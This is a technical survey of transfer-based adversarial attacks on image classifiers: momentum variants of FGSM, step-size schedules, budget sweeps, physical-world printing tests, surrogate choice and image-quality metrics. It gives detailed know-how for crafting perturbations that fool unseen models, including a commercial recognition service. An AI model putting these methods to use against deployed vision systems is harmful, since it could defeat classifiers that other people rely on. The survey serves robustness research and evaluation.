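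A better control would be to raise the budget of I-FGSM until its perturbations had the same actual L2 size as those of MI-FGSM. If the difference in transfer disappeared, size would be enough to explain it. Another test would be to keep the signs of the finished I-FGSM perturbation and stretch every changed pixel to the full ε. If the stretched images still transferred less often than MI-FGSM images, the remaining difference would come from the signs that momentum produces. Comparing the surrogate's loss around perturbations of equal size would then show whether MI-FGSM avoids narrow local maxima.

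### The Nesterov look-ahead

Momentum can also carry a pixel too far. Consider an image with a single value whose loss rises until the value has changed by +4 and falls beyond that. The normalised gradient is then +1 below the peak and −1 above it. With α = 1.6 and μ = 1, the value changes as follows:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
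| I-FGSM | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| NI-FGSM | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

MI-FGSM passes the peak at the third step, but its running sum is 3 by then, so the value keeps rising until three downward gradients cancel the sum.

The last row shows NI-FGSM, which Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, adapted from an optimisation method that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983. The attacker first jumps ahead in the direction of the running sum and computes the gradient there:

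xₜⁿᵉˢ = xₜ + α · μ · gₜ

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜⁿᵉˢ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜⁿᵉˢ, y)‖₁

The step still starts from xₜ and uses the sign of gₜ₊₁. In the example, the jump before the third step lands at 6.4, where the gradient is already negative, so the running sum starts to shrink one step earlier and the value stays close to the peak.

Lin and colleagues argue that this correction helps the attack leave poor local maxima sooner. They ran NI-FGSM and MI-FGSM on Inception-v3 with 4 to 16 steps, and NI-FGSM transferred more often at the same number of steps.

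On real images, however, the jump given by the formula is so small that it could hardly change the gradient. The absolute values in gₜ add up to at most t, so on a 299 × 299 colour image, the jump before the tenth step shifts pixel values by an average of at most 1.6 × 9 / 268,203, or about 0.00005 grey levels. The improvement therefore suggests that the program scaled its gradients differently from the formula. Dividing by the mean absolute gradient, for example, makes the jump 268,203 times as long. This change doesn't affect MI-FGSM, which uses only the sign of the sum.

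### Variance tuning

NI-FGSM uses the gradient at one other point. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, use many points around the image, on the grounds that a gradient from a single point may reflect details peculiar to the surrogate. Their attack, VMI-FGSM, adds a correction to each gradient before it enters the running sum:

V(x) = (average gradient at 20 random neighbours of x) − (gradient at x)

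gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) + V(xₜ₋₁)) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) + V(xₜ₋₁)‖₁

Wang and He call V the gradient variance, although it is a difference between two gradients, not a statistical variance. V is computed from the previous image and is zero at the first step. If the gradient changes little between steps, the gradient at xₜ nearly cancels the one that V subtracts, leaving approximately the average gradient over the neighbourhood.

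The attacker creates each neighbour by adding random noise of up to 1.5ε to every pixel. At ε = 16 that is up to 24 grey levels, so neighbours can lie outside the budget, but the attack uses only their gradients. If the noise range is zero, V is zero and the method becomes MI-FGSM. Each step requires 21 gradient computations instead of one.

When adversarial examples made on Inception-v3 were tested on Inception-v4, adding variance tuning to MI-FGSM raised the success rate from 43.6% to 71.7%. Larger perturbations could explain a gain that large only if MI-FGSM left much of its budget unused. Better update directions seem the more likely cause, because averaging gradients over nearby points removes features of the loss that are narrower than the range those points are sampled from.

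### Momentum in Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use momentum for a different purpose. Their Auto-PGD is a white-box attack for measuring how well a defended model resists, so transfer plays no part in its design. It begins with a step size of η = 2ε, long enough to cross the budget from one edge to the other. While the steps are that long, the momentum term preserves some of the previous direction. Each iteration takes an ordinary PGD step to a point z and then blends it with the last move:

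zₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + 0.75 · (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

The new step has a weight of 0.75 and the previous move 0.25. Away from the edge of the budget, a gradient from two steps ago has a weight of about 5%, whereas it has full weight in MI-FGSM at μ = 1. The blend also combines signed steps, which don't reflect the size of the gradient. A pixel like B, whose gradient alternates in sign, would settle into swings of 0.6η instead of η but would not start moving steadily upwards.

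Auto-PGD also adjusts its step size as it runs. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after 22 steps and then at shorter and shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the last check left it unchanged and the best loss has not improved since then. After each halving, it restarts from the best image so far.

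Croce and Hein developed this scheme because a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence, even on convex problems. They compared it with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 defended models. The fixed-step version that most often did best used the same momentum term and steps of ε/4. With the cross-entropy loss, it reduced the models' average accuracy to 54.84%, while Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00%. On average, adapting the step size added little to a version of PGD that already had momentum and a well-chosen step.

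### Sign steps need not converge

An attack converges if its loss approaches the highest value within the budget as the number of steps grows. *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*, by Long, Tao and colleagues, notes that nobody had proved this for MI-FGSM or NI-FGSM. Proofs exist for Polyak's original method, but they do not cover MI-FGSM, which combines his momentum with a sign function, gradient normalisation and clipping. Many of the proofs also require a momentum weight that steadily rises or falls, whereas attackers usually keep μ constant. Long and colleagues also cite a 2019 paper by Karimireddy and colleagues, who found convex problems on which sign steps never reach the best point.

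A small example shows how this can happen. Let a and b be the changes to two pixels, and let the loss be

J(a, b) = −|a − b − 0.8| − ½|a + b − 10|

This function is concave, so it has no local maximum other than the global one, at a = 5.4 and b = 4.6. At the original image the gradient is (1.5, −0.5), so I-FGSM with α = 1.6 moves to (1.6, −1.6). The gradient there is (−0.5, 1.5), so the next step returns to (0, 0) and the cycle repeats. Shorter steps do not help, because the gradient's two components always have opposite signs, which keeps a + b at 0 when it should rise to 10.

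Steps proportional to the gradient would make progress, because the two gradients add up to (1, 1). MI-FGSM with μ = 1 also breaks the cycle, because its running sum after two steps is (0.5, 0.5). It then overshoots, and after ten steps it reaches (11.2, 9.6), where the loss is −6.2, slightly lower than the −5.8 at the original image.

In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) connect this weakness with a drop in transfer. They attacked ResNet-50 with ε = 16/255 and tested the resulting images on Inception-v3. I-FGSM's success rate fell from 37.1% at step 2 to 15.5% at step 20. MI-FGSM's success rate also declined but was more stable.

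Failure to converge is only one possible reason for the fall. With α = ε/T, a two-step attack takes steps of 8 grey levels and a 20-step attack takes steps of 0.8. If the signs were random, the root-mean-square change per pixel would be 11.3 grey levels for the two-step attack and 3.6 for the 20-step attack. The longer attack may therefore transfer less often partly because its perturbation is smaller. In a ten-step test, I-FGSM also fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.7% of images. Tao and colleagues themselves describe the decline in transfer as a sign of overfitting, which is a different problem from failing to reach a high loss.

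### Shrinking the steps

Their remedy starts by rewriting the sign of a gradient g as g/|g|. A sign step then becomes an ordinary gradient step whose length is multiplied by α/|g|, separately for each pixel. As the gradient shrinks near a peak, this multiplier grows, and the pixel continues to move by α when it ought to settle. Tao and colleagues prevent the multiplier from ever increasing. If m is a pixel's running sum, computed as in MI-FGSM, the update is

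dₜ = min(1/|mₜ₊₁|, dₜ₋₁), with d₀ = 1

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + αₜ · dₜ · mₜ₊₁}

The pixel therefore moves by αₜ times its running sum, divided by the largest absolute value the sum has reached so far or by 1, whichever is larger. If the running sum is 2, then 4, then 1, this rule with a constant αₜ = α moves the pixel by α, α and α/4, while MI-FGSM moves it by α each time. As with NI-FGSM, the gradients need a larger scale than L1 normalisation gives them, or a large image would barely change.

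The rule raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 36.3% to 41.3% on adversarial images made with ResNet-50 and tested on Inception-v3. But Tao and colleagues also chose a base step two to four times the usual ε/T, so a pixel could reach the edge of its budget in three to five steps. The comparison does not separate the effect of the shrinking from that of the longer steps.

They also prove a convergence result. If the loss is concave over the whole budget, the base step shrinks as 1/√t and the momentum weight decays towards zero, then the average of the images from all T steps has a loss within O(1/√T) of the maximum. Quadrupling the number of steps therefore halves the guaranteed gap. The experiments instead use a constant base step and the final image rather than the average, and their momentum weight falls by less than 1% over ten steps.

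The constant in the bound also matters. If M is the largest L1 norm of the gradient within the budget, the losses of any two images in the budget differ by at most 2εM. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the published bound improves on this limit only when T exceeds about 90 billion, even with the best base step. The theorem shows that the method eventually converges, but gives no information about a ten-step attack.

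Concavity is a doubtful assumption too. Tao and colleagues justify it by noting that the budget is small and that a successful attack raises the loss, but a loss can rise across a small region without being concave. Within any one linear piece of a ReLU network, the cross-entropy loss is convex, so any concavity has to come from the joins between pieces. A concave loss also has no poor local maxima, so the assumption rules out the problem that Dong and colleagues wanted momentum to solve.

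### The adaptive matrix

In December 2025, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, had proposed another replacement for the sign. Their attack, AdaMI, divides each pixel's running sum by a measure of its recent size:

vₜ₊₁ = β · vₜ + (1 − β) · gₜ₊₁²

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + αₜ · gₜ₊₁ / √vₜ₊₁}

The adaptive matrix is the collection of these v values, one for each pixel. Setting β = 0 makes √v equal to |g|, so the division gives the sign of g, and the attack becomes MI-FGSM if the step size is the same. With a larger β, a pixel takes a longer step when its running sum is larger in magnitude than it has recently been, and a shorter step when it is smaller. Adam, a common optimiser for training networks, similarly averages squared gradients, whereas AdaMI averages squared running sums.

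The convergence proof for AdaMI again assumes a concave loss and decaying momentum. The method's step size, α/√t, does not depend on the total number of steps, so the attacker does not have to fix that number in advance. With ε = 8/255 and ResNet-34 as the surrogate, AdaMI raised the success rate against Inception-v3 slightly, from 36.8% to 38.4%, but also distorted the images more. The Fréchet Inception distance, which measures how much a set of images differs from the originals, rose from 30.3 to 34.6.

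Tao and colleagues acknowledge that AdaMI's gains are sometimes marginal. They explain that the method is designed to raise the surrogate's loss efficiently, while transfer also depends on factors such as the loss function and the interactions between perturbed pixels. Their baseline results support this explanation. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate, ResNet-34, on 99.6% of images but Inception-v3 on only 20.6%, so a better optimiser had almost no room to improve on the surrogate.

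## Experiments that vary the budget, the decay factor and the number of steps

MI-FGSM is usually run with a budget of 16, ten steps and a decay factor of 1. These settings come from experiments that Dong and colleagues published in 2017, and most later studies of transfer attacks copied them. At these settings, momentum roughly doubles the success rate against unseen models. The gain at other settings is harder to establish, because changing one setting usually changes another.

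### The 2017 comparison

Dong and colleagues attacked seven ImageNet networks. Four had ordinary training: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152. The other three had ensemble adversarial training, which adds attacks computed on several other networks to the training images. The test set was 1,000 images that all seven networks classified correctly, so clean error was zero. These are the success rates when Inception-v3 was the surrogate:

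| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (white-box) | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception-v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-v3, ensemble adversarial training, version 1 | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception-v3, ensemble adversarial training, version 2 | 10.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarial training | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

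The other three surrogates gave similar results. Across the twelve pairs of different networks with ordinary training, the average success rate was 29% for FGSM, 24% for I-FGSM and 52% for MI-FGSM. Against the adversarially trained networks, MI-FGSM averaged 17% and reached at most 26.1%, with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate.

The I-FGSM and MI-FGSM runs used the same images, surrogate, budget and number of steps, and differed only in the decay factor. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of momentum, but only at ten steps.

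Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, repeated the test with their own 1,000 images and got similar figures. From Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, FGSM succeeded on 32.1% of images, I-FGSM on 27.5%, MI-FGSM on 54.3% and PGD, which they also tried, on 18.9%. PGD did worse than I-FGSM on all twelve pairs of networks with ordinary training, so the random start reduced transfer. One likely reason is that the random start leaves part of the budget unused. If a pixel starts at a random point between −ε and +ε and then takes ten steps of ε/10 in one direction, it ends at 75% of its budget on average. With I-FGSM it would reach 100%.

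Dong and colleagues also attacked several networks at once by averaging their logits. With Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152 as surrogates, MI-FGSM fooled the held-out Inception-v3 on 87.9% of images, compared with 72.1% for I-FGSM and 45.7% for FGSM. With a single surrogate, the best results against Inception-v3 were 37.8% for I-FGSM and 69.8% for MI-FGSM, so using three surrogates helped I-FGSM about as much as adding momentum did. With three surrogates, I-FGSM also did much better than FGSM, which suggests that taking many steps harms transfer mainly when all of them follow one network's gradients.

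Dong and colleagues attacked each adversarially trained network with 20 steps of MI-FGSM, using the other six networks as surrogates. The attack succeeded on 23.3% to 40.3% of images. Two of the six surrogates were adversarially trained, so the improvement could come from the number of surrogates, the adversarial training of those two or the extra steps.

### Three settings tied together

When the step size is the budget ε divided by the number of steps T, a sweep (a series of runs across a range of values) over one of these three settings also changes at least one of the others. The table gives the ranges that the main experiments covered, in grey levels.

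| Setting varied | Settings fixed | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, 1 to 40 | Step size of 1 | Number of steps, 1 to 40 |
| Budget, 1 to 30 | 10 steps | Step size, 0.1 to 3 |
| Number of steps, 1 to 20 | Budget of 16 | Step size, 16 to 0.8 |
| Step size, 0.8 to 1.2 times ε/T | Budget of 16, 10 steps | Farthest a pixel can move, 12.8 to 16 |
| Decay factor, 0 to 2 | Budget, step size and number of steps | How often pixels reverse, and so the size of the perturbation |

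Dong and colleagues raised the decay factor μ from 0 to 2 in increments of 0.1, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Success against each unseen network rose to a peak near μ = 1 and then fell. The fall makes sense because MI-FGSM approaches FGSM as μ grows. At μ = 2, the first gradient has a weight of 512 in the tenth step, while the other nine gradients have a combined weight of 511.

They then varied the number of steps from 1 to 10. I-FGSM's success against unseen networks gradually declined, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Yin and colleagues continued to 20 steps and found that MI-FGSM's success declined too, so momentum only delays the loss of transfer.

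The budget sweep ran from 1 to 40, with ResNet-152 as the unseen network. Success rates rose roughly linearly for all three attacks, and fastest for MI-FGSM. Dong and colleagues concluded that MI-FGSM needs a smaller budget to reach a given success rate. But they fixed the step size at 1, so an attack with a budget of 40 also took 40 steps. At a budget of 1 the three attacks are identical, since each takes one step of 1. As the budget grows, the larger budget helps I-FGSM but the additional steps hurt it, so MI-FGSM's growing lead over I-FGSM is partly due to the number of steps.

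Yin and colleagues kept the number of steps at ten while they raised the budget from 1 to 30, and attack success against Inception-v4 rose steadily. The benefit of a larger budget therefore does not depend on extra steps. Their step size grew with the budget, but this is hard to avoid when the same ten steps must cover more distance.

### Why FGSM can get worse with a larger budget

On the surrogate itself, the iterative attacks soon reached a 100% success rate as the budget grew, but FGSM's success rate fell at large budgets. Dong and colleagues attribute this drop to FGSM's assumption that the decision boundary is linear. For example, suppose the margin along FGSM's single direction drops below zero at a distance of 4 grey levels and rises above zero again at 12. FGSM then succeeds with a budget of 8 but fails with a budget of 16. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient at each step,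 so it can turn back.

The larger budget does not make the image safer, because it still allows the successful perturbation of 8. An attacker who tried several step lengths up to ε and kept any that worked could never do worse with a larger budget.

At very large budgets FGSM becomes more effective again for a different reason: the perturbation makes the image unrecognisable even to people. In the first of their 2016 studies, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with budgets from 2 to 128. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy stayed about the same up to a budget of 32, then fell almost to zero by 128, where people could no longer recognise the images. I-FGSM lowered accuracy more than FGSM at budgets below 48 but stopped improving beyond that. It took steps of 1, and the number of steps rose with the budget,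 from 5 at a budget of 4 to 132 at a budget of 128.

### What a larger budget adds

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives exact figures for the smaller budgets. The table shows how many images Inception-v3 still classified correctly under white-box attack. The last attack is iterative and targets the class with the lowest predicted probability.

| Attack | Unaltered | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
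|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| I-FGSM | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Most of the loss in accuracy occurs at a budget of 2. Raising the budget from 2 to 16 lowers the network's accuracy by only another 4 points under FGSM and 5.5 under I-FGSM.

The I-FGSM row conflicts with the results of Dong and colleagues, whose I-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on every image at a budget of 16. Clean error cannot explain the difference, because it would make the attack in the table look more successful. The cause is unclear, though the two groups used different code and possibly different copies of the network. The white-box I-FGSM figures in the 2016 studies may therefore apply to only one implementation.

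A larger budget improves transfer more than it improves success against the surrogate. Kurakin and colleagues tested attacks between two copies of Inception-v3 trained from different random starting weights. When they raised the budget from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the surrogate grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the other copy grew by more than 20%. A larger budget can therefore help even an attacker who already fools the surrogate almost every time.

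The gaps between attacks in these tests depend on which images are counted. Among images that fooled the first copy at a budget of 16, 56% of the FGSM images also fooled the second, compared with 46% for I-FGSM and 13% for the least-likely-class attack. Over all the altered images, the second copy's error rates were 52%, 51% and 32%, so FGSM's lead over I-FGSM shrinks from ten points to one. FGSM fooled the first copy less often, and its successes were probably on easier images, which raised its rate in the first count. The second count includes the error rate of about 22% on unaltered images, so the least-likely-class attack added only about ten points.

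Budget sweeps can also overstate the robustness of defended networks. Kurakin and colleagues adversarially trained one network on FGSM images, and it classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly but 88.7% of FGSM images at a budget of 8. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and the network had learned to infer the label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking and avoided it by training on one-step attacks that do not use the true label. They also drew a new budget between 0 and 16 for each training image, because a network trained at one fixed budget was robust only to attacks at that budget. The resulting network was still 73.9% accurate against the one-step attack at a budget of 16, but only 1.5% accurate against the iterative least-likely-class attack.

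### Printed and photographed images

A perturbation that works on the exact pixel values may fail when the image is photographed. To test this, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor light and cropped the photographs automatically. They used 102 images for each combination of attack and budget. They took the images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, and measured the share that it classified correctly again in the photographs. This share is called the destruction rate.

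| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| I-FGSM | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

Perturbations with larger budgets generally survived printing and photography better, and FGSM perturbations survived better than iterative ones at every budget. The iterative attacks were therefore stronger than FGSM on the digital images but weaker on the photographs. At a budget of 16, the least-likely-class attack reduced the network's accuracy to 1.0% on the digital images and 60.0% on the photographs, while FGSM reduced it to about 36% on both. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy.

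Restricting the test to the adversarial images that the classifier misclassified most confidently lowered FGSM's destruction rate at a budget of 16 to 5.1%, but raised I-FGSM's from 40.4% to 60.0%. This unexpected rise suggests that iterative attacks reach very high confidence by fitting details that a photograph does not preserve.

These percentages are rough. The 12.5% for FGSM comes from about 50 images, and each condition used a different random selection, so accuracy on photographs of unaltered images ranged from 63.7% to 79.8%. At a budget of 16, the network misclassified 64% of the FGSM photographs, but it also misclassified 20% of the photographs of the unaltered images printed beside them.

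A larger test, on 1,000 images at a budget of 16, used simple digital changes instead of a camera. Changing brightness or contrast stopped fewer than 5% of FGSM and I-FGSM images from fooling the classifier, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression stopped up to 80% or 90% of images from the iterative attacks. This fits the explanation, since blur and compression remove fine detail.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a similar experiment at budgets of 2 to 16, in which printing destroyed both ordinary FGSM and ordinary PGD perturbations. When the attack computed its loss from the network's predictions on the photographed images, accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases. The budgets were therefore large enough, and the ordinary attacks failed because they had optimised for the digital images rather than the photographs.

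### Ablations on newer models

In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) varied the decay factor, the step size and the number of steps to see how much each mattered. They used 10,000 ImageNet images and kept the budget at 16. The surrogate was VGG-16, and the targets included convolutional networks and two transformers, ViT and Swin, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another.

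The best decay factor was 1.0 or 1.2 for most attacks, close to the peak Dong and colleagues had found. Yin and colleagues similarly reported that an attack based on the Adam optimiser transferred best when its weight on past gradients was close to 1, so that all ten gradients counted almost equally. The evidence for μ = 1 is more consistent than the evidence for any particular budget or number of steps, but Zhang and colleagues averaged over their target models, so transformers alone might favour another value.

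The number of steps made a much larger difference. With ten steps, I-FGSM had an average success rate of 36.1% and MI-FGSM 55.6%. With the best setting for each attack, the rates were 51.6% and 56.7%, which reduces the benefit of momentum from 19.5 points to 5.1. I-FGSM transferred less often as steps were added, so its best setting probably used only a few. Most of momentum's advantage in the standard comparison therefore comes from testing I-FGSM with a number of steps that suits it badly. Momentum is still useful to an attacker who wants many steps for white-box success, or who cannot test on the target to find the best number.

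The best number of steps depends on the attack. The variance-tuned VMI-FGSM improved up to 20 steps, and its best setting raised its success rate from 69.5% to 73.8%. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) reports that gains for a newer attack level off at around ten steps. I-FGSM fared worst, losing more than half its success by step 20 in Tao and colleagues' tests on decaying steps.

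Steps somewhat longer than ε/T helped several momentum attacks. Zhang and colleagues explain that longer steps can carry an attack past poor local maxima, but longer steps also make the perturbation larger. With ten steps of ε/10, a pixel that takes one step in the opposite direction ends at 80% of its budget, compared with 96% when the steps are 1.2 times as long. At the low end of their range, 0.8 times ε/T, no pixel can pass 80% even if it never reverses, so the attack has a smaller budget in practice.

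Zhang and colleagues also tried steps that shrink during the attack. In one schedule, each step is 2.7 times as long as the next, so the first of ten steps uses 63% of the budget and the other nine share 37%. The later steps are too short to reverse the first, so every pixel's total change has the same sign as under FGSM. Yet with this schedule I-FGSM succeeded 37.8% of the time and MI-FGSM 59.9%. Since the signs are the same in both attacks, the difference must come from how far each pixel moved.

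However, perturbation size alone does not explain the result. FGSM is I-FGSM with a single step, so it cannot have scored above I-FGSM's best rate of 51.6%, even though it moves every pixel the full distance. Evidently, keeping FGSM's signs but moving some pixels less than others improves transfer. Momentum can therefore beat FGSM without finding better signs if it moves the right pixels furthest.

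Zhang and colleagues tested whether such adjustments matter outside the laboratory by sending 100 altered images per attack to Google's image-recognition service. Adjusting the settings raised the average success rate of five attacks from 23.6% to about 35%. A new attack with tuned settings could easily outperform an old one with default settings by that much, even if its method were no better.

### Transformers

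Tao and colleagues compared the attacks on convolutional networks and transformers at the standard settings of ε = 16 and ten steps. ViT-B/16 and PiT-B are transformers, and the other networks in the table are convolutional.

| Surrogate | Target | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 18.5% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | 6.8% | 12.5% |
| VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 | 8.0% | 15.6% |
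| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | 18.0% | 41.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Inception-v3 | 25.4% | 47.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | PiT-B | 29.0% | 50.2% |

Momentum about doubles the success rate here too, at the same ten steps that put I-FGSM at a disadvantage. MI-FGSM images also transferred better from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50, where 41.2% fooled the target model, than in the reverse direction, where 12.5% did.

Newer attacks achieve much higher success rates with the same budget. OPS, which averages gradients over many shifted and transformed copies of the image, raised the success rate of adversarial images made on ResNet-50 to 88.8% against ViT-B/16 and 98.2% against Inception-v3. It also uses momentum, but most of its advantage over MI-FGSM comes from the averaging.

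### The choice of surrogate

Changing the surrogate can change the success rate as much as doubling the budget. MI-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 with 36.3% of the adversarial images generated on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16. In the earlier work on the adaptive matrix, Tao and colleagues got 36.8% from ResNet-34 with a budget of 8. The two experiments may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

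*Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, tests the effect of the surrogate. The researchers used four small architectures, three convolutional and one transformer, each in a standard version and a version adversarially trained with a budget of 2. They attacked all eight networks with a budget of 16 and tested the resulting images on 16 larger networks, half of them adversarially trained. The attack, MIG, uses momentum with μ = 1 but replaces the ordinary gradient with one based on 20 copies of the image at different brightness levels.

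The test measured the target models' accuracy on 2,000 images, including those they misclassified without any attack. Dividing the drop in accuracy by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the attack's approximate success rate on images the models originally classified correctly.

| Surrogates | Targets | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
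| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 79% |

Switching to adversarially trained surrogates tripled the success rate against adversarially trained targets, with the same budget, number of steps and decay factor. Most of the 2017 comparison used standard surrogates, and a target's resistance to those attacks is therefore weak evidence that it resists transfer attacks in general.

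The advantage of adversarially trained source models was much smaller against standard targets, and it disappeared when the source and target belonged to the same architecture family. Images made on a standard DenseNet-121 reduced a standard DenseNet-201 to 8.5% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for images made on the adversarially trained DenseNet-121. The same happened between small and large EfficientNets and between small and large vision transformers.

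The researchers suggest this is because adversarially trained networks rely on features that many networks share, such as the head and legs of an ostrich, while standard networks rely more on textures such as feathers. They base this on maps of which pixels influenced the predictions for example images, so the explanation is plausible but not tested as a cause. Adversarial training may also make a network's gradients change less from step to step. Pixel changes would then reverse direction less often, and the surrogate would produce larger perturbations within the same budget. Measuring the L2 size of the perturbations from both kinds of surrogate would show how much this contributes.

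## Image-quality measurements of the distortion

A perturbation budget limits only the largest change to any pixel value, so two attacks with the same budget can distort an image by different amounts. Researchers measure the distortion by comparing attacked images with the originals, most often using PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. By these measures, nearly all transfer attacks distort images more than PGD does at the same budget. But some of them distort images much less than PGD when each attack uses only the budget it needs to reach the same success rate. MI-FGSM does so only against some targets.

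### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value. For 8-bit images,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means less distortion. Doubling the squared error lowers PSNR by about 3 dB. PSNR depends only on the perturbation's L2 norm and the number of pixel values, not on the pattern of the changes.

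Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, showed why the pattern matters. They altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of about 210, which is a PSNR of 24.9 dB. One version differed from the original only by a uniform shift in brightness, while others were visibly blurred or damaged by JPEG compression. Their structural similarity index (SSIM) separates such cases by comparing small patches of the two images and averaging the results. For one patch,

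SSIM = [(2μμ′ + c₁)(2s + c₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)]

Here μ and μ′ are the mean values of the original and altered patches, σ² and σ′² are their variances, and s is their covariance. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by nearly zero. Identical patches score 1. The boat image scored 0.99 with shifted brightness, 0.71 when blurred and 0.69 when compressed.

SSIM penalises noise more in smooth areas than in textured ones. Suppose an attack moves every value in a patch up or down by 16, in a pattern unrelated to the patch's content. The mean stays the same, the variance rises by 256 and the covariance equals the original variance. With the usual c₂ of 58.5, a patch of sky with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels scores 0.30, while a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 50 scores 0.95.

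Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the activations that the two images produce inside a neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, defined it as

LPIPS(x, x′) = sum over layers l of [ average over positions of ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗ − y′ₗ)‖₂² ]

At each position in a layer, yₗ and y′ₗ are the lists of activations for the two images, scaled to unit length. The weights wₗ set how much each channel counts, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. LPIPS is 0 for identical images and increases as the difference between the images grows.

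The weights in LPIPS were fitted to people's choices of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Even before fitting, distances based on classification networks agreed with those choices 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 63% for squared error and SSIM. People agreed with one another only about 74% of the time. The distortions included noise, blur and compression, but not adversarial attacks. LPIPS may treat attacks differently because it uses an image classifier such as AlexNet, and attacks are designed to change what classifiers compute.

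### How much of the budget an attack uses

PSNR has a lowest possible value for each L∞ budget. The squared error is largest when every pixel value moves by the full budget. At 16/255 that gives an MSE of 16², so

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / 16²) = 20 · log₁₀(15.94) ≈ 24.05 dB

Halving the budget raises this floor by 6.02 dB, to 30.07 dB at 8/255. At 2/255 it is 42.11 dB. For an attack at 16/255, the share of the largest possible squared change is

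share = 10^((24.05 − PSNR) / 10)

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a PSNR of 28.61 dB for PGD and 26.92 dB for MI-FGSM, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 1,000 images from the ImageNet-compatible set. PGD therefore made about 35% of the largest squared change the budget allows, and MI-FGSM about 52%. The root-mean-square changes were about 9.5 and 11.5 grey levels, respectively. MI-FGSM was expected to use more of the same budget because momentum makes pixels reverse direction less often.

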